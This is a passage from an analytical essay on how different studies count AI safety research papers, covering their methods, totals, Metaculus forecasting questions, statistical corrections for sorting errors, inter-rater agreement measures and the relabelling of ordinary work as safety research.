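ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* has one of the largest totals, at about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Bengio and colleagues cited similar estimates of 1% to 3%. ETO had staff at CSET, a think tank, label articles by hand. It then wrote simple automatic rules, based on keywords and other clues, to label many more, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on English-language AI articles. ETO says the classifier produces some false positives. Its later table for 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 articles from American organisations, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

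Riedel and Deibel's total is far smaller. They tried to be complete only for formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that work at least partly on transformative AI safety, and found about 360 items. Their database has about 570 more, including blog posts and older papers, but its coverage of these is patchy.

Even the direction of the trend depended on what Riedel and Deibel counted. The number of technical papers from the safety organisations fell by 32%, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, it fell by 11%, from 92 to 82. With blog posts included, the number rose by 29%, from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

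Their dating rule could also make a bet hard to settle. They date a preprint, a paper released before peer review, by its first appearance, but switch to the publication date if a journal publishes it. A paper released in 2019 and published in 2021 moves from the 2019 total to the 2021 total. Two people who counted the 2019 papers at different times could get different answers without either making a mistake.

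In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, that gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow use.

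Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from their review that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. The largest group of papers they found dealt with noise and outliers in data. Their search made that result likely because it included "robust", a standard word for statistical methods that tolerate bad data. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. Their review is still good evidence that a search for "safety" papers finds a lot of ordinary engineering.

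Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 about interpretability. None was about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. IAPS's web page for the report describes an earlier version, which had only 61 papers because faulty code had left some out. Correcting the code raised the total by 31%. More may still be missing. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the report, *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work in the period.

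Silva made the newest and most detailed of these counts, using language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One model screened every paper, then a second checked those that seemed to be about safety or ethics and rejected any in which that concern was minor. This left 2,182 safety papers. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

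Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control of untrusted models. Silva counts these 28 as the research on catastrophic risk. That is probably too low, because it leaves out 113 papers on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. It also leaves out the conferences' workshops and the reports that companies publish themselves. Adding the scalable oversight papers would bring the count to 141, which is still only 0.2% of all papers at the ten conferences.

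### Why the totals differ

| Count | Where it looked | Main test | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles | Content, broadly defined | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | Keywords, then main topic | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| Silva | Ten conferences | Content, then how central safety is | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
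| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases, plus citations | Stated motive and general relevance | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
| Riedel and Deibel | 17 organisations | Motive | 2016–2020 | About 360 |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies | Likely use | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 |

ETO counted about 7,500 papers a year, and Riedel and Deibel about 72. Most of this hundredfold gap exists because they were trying to measure different things. ETO includes research on bias, robustness and explainability from anywhere in the world, whereas Riedel and Deibel set out to count research motivated by TAI and looked for it mainly where people with that motivation worked.

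Percentages are no easier to compare. Silva's definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's, yet safety makes up 3.1% of the papers Silva counted and only 2% of those ETO counted. Silva looked only at leading conferences, where safety is a popular subject, and included 2024 and 2025, when safety research grew fastest. ETO's 2% is a share of more than two million articles, many of them in fields where few people have heard of AI safety.

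ETO's 2% and Silva's 6.4% for 2025 are both correct, but comparing them can't show that safety's share has tripled.

### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters have predicted a count of this kind. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) covers papers posted on arXiv, a large preprint website, from 2021 through 2026. It closed to forecasts in February 2025 and is due to resolve on 31 December 2026. The median forecast was 7,121, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 4,841 to about 10,060.

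Two shorter Metaculus questions on the same subjects have already resolved. One covered the six months from 14 December 2020, when forecasters expected 287 papers and there were 260. The other covered the two years from February 2021 and resolved at 1,211, against a median forecast of 1,464. If the six-year question counts papers in the same way, its first two years produced about 1,200. Reaching 7,121 would then take almost 1,500 papers a year over the remaining four years, about two and a half times the earlier rate. That is quite plausible, because Silva's count of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. On a ten-year Metaculus question, forecasters expected about 14,500 papers by February 2031.

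These questions can be answered without a panel of judges, and two people who add up the same list will get the same number. But the title joins three subjects with "or", so a paper that explains why a bank's software refused a loan counts as much as one on controlling superhuman AI. Readers would learn very little from a total of 7,121 about how many of the papers concerned catastrophe.

A question writer could keep the advantages of such a count while having people read a random sample of the papers. Suppose there are 7,000 papers, and readers find that 30 in a sample of 300 meet the comparative definition. The estimate would be 700 papers (10% of 7,000), with a 95% confidence interval of about 460 to 940. A resolution council could rule on the few papers the readers disagreed about.

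### Correcting a count for mistakes

When few papers qualify, wrong acceptances can outnumber correct ones, as they did under the rule that counted 293 papers when only 100 were about catastrophic risk. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers qualify, and that a sorter (a person or program) finds 90% of these and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. The sorter accepts 18 of the 20 qualifying papers and 49 of the other 980, for a count of 67.

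Anyone who knows the error rates can work backwards. Let *N* be the number of papers, *T* the number that truly qualify, *s* the share of those that the sorter finds, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly accepts. The reported number *R* is the good papers it finds plus the bad ones it lets in:

*R* = *sT* + *f*(*N* − *T*)

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms in *T* gives *R* = *fN* + (*s* − *f*)*T*, and therefore:

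*T* = (*R* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (67 − 0.05 × 1,000) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 17 / 0.85 = 20. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula is weak because its answer depends so much on *f*. Assuming a wrong-acceptance rate of 4% would correct the count from 67 to 31. Assuming 6% would give 8, and 7% would give a negative number of papers. The value of *s* matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the answer from 20 to about 23.

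Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point would require checking about 1,800 papers that don't qualify. With only 1,000 papers in total, it would be quicker to read them all, but the check might be worthwhile for a collection of 70,000.

It is usually easier to read every paper the sorter accepted. Checking all 67 would remove the 49 mistakes and leave 18. Dividing 18 by 0.9 to allow for the papers the sorter missed gives 20 again, without requiring *f*. If the sorter found only 80% of the good papers, this estimate would be too low by two or three papers.

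Error rates from one set of papers may also be wrong for another. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers whose subjects they already knew. The safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3%. At that rate, the keywords would have matched roughly 42,000 irrelevant papers in the full collection of 102,329. Only 11,831 papers matched any safety or ethics keyword, so the formula would give a negative answer. The test papers were evidently not typical of the collection. To remove false positives, Roytburg and Miller had a language model read every paper that matched, which reduced the total to 6,442.

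### Measuring whether readers agree

All of this assumes that each paper has a correct classification. If careful readers often disagree about whether a paper qualifies, an error rate means little, because the rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of papers on which two readers give the same answer. It is misleading when few papers qualify. Suppose two readers sort 1,000 papers as follows:

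| | Reader B accepts | Reader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A accepts | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reader A rejects | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 papers, or 98%, but most of those are papers that nobody would have accepted. Of the 30 papers that at least one of them accepted, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that would be expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

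κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each reader accepts 2% of the papers. If they chose at random, both would accept a given paper 0.04% of the time and both would reject it 96.04% of the time, so they would agree 96.08% of the time by chance. They actually agree 98% of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so these readers are only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

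Silva measured kappa by having a language model from another company repeat the sorting on samples of papers. The two models agreed well about whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed much less about whether that concern was one of the paper's main goals or only a side note. They gave the same answer to this second question 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because 77% of the papers passed this test, which makes chance agreement high and so lowers kappa. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less affected by such imbalances, was 0.79. Silva still calls the main-goal label the weakest of the labels.

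This is another reason to sort research by content rather than motive. If two models given the same abstract and instructions produce different answers about how much the authors cared about safety, people in a dispute over money are unlikely to agree either.

Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120, which is exactly 92.5%, so the figure appears to be plain agreement without kappa's correction for chance. If each person accepted about half of the papers, kappa would be around 0.85, which is still high.

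Neither study tested the comparative definition, which also requires readers to judge how bad a possible harm would be. The parties to a bet could run a trial to measure how well readers agree on it before settling the terms. If 2% of papers qualify, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four that do, so they should add plenty of papers that are likely to qualify. They could then compare different wordings on the same sample and keep the one with the highest kappa, provided it still captured what they meant. That condition matters because two readers who accepted every paper containing the word "existential" would have a kappa of 1, but their count would be useless.

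### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

Researchers may also change how they describe their work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety probably helps AI companies attract staff and customers, and academics may want to please funders.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They define "safetywashing" as presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. To detect it, they combined results from 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also did best on tests described as measuring safety or alignment.

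Scores on alignment tests often correlated with the capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as similar to a test of ability as those tests typically were to each other. A company could therefore have raised its alignment score just by training a larger model.

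A high correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a property is unimportant, since some dangers may shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either. The models they tested are long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But the method still works on newer models, and they recommended that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report this correlation.

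Silva cites the study as the reason for putting general improvements in reliability in a separate class that doesn't add to the safety total. This keeps an ordinary paper on image recognition from counting as safety research merely because it mentions safety. The separate class helps less with research on human feedback, the largest group in the IAPS count, because the same work can make a chatbot both safer and more useful. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between research on safety and research on usefulness.

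Nobody knows how much of the recent growth is relabelling. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, which is very fast for a field whose researchers need years of training. Some people probably moved into safety from other subjects, and others may have kept doing the same work under a new name. Silva did find that safety became more central to the papers as the field grew, which is some evidence against mere relabelling. But Silva used models to assess this from titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to relabel.

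Correcting a count for sorting mistakes also fails when researchers relabel their work. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 papers qualify each year, and that a sorter finds all of them but also accepts any other paper whose abstract mentions catastrophe. In the first year, 10 other papers mention it, so the sorter reports 30. By the second year the term has become fashionable and 49 other papers use it, so the sorter reports 69, and research seems to have more than doubled. Correcting the second count with the first year's error rate would give 59, still almost three times the true number.

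The error rate therefore has to be measured again for every year in the count. For a stricter check, readers could sort a sample of old and new papers by their methods and results, with the dates and the sentences about motive and importance removed. If many of the new "safety" papers then looked just like the reliability papers of 2020, much of the growth in the count would come from a change in what the work is called.
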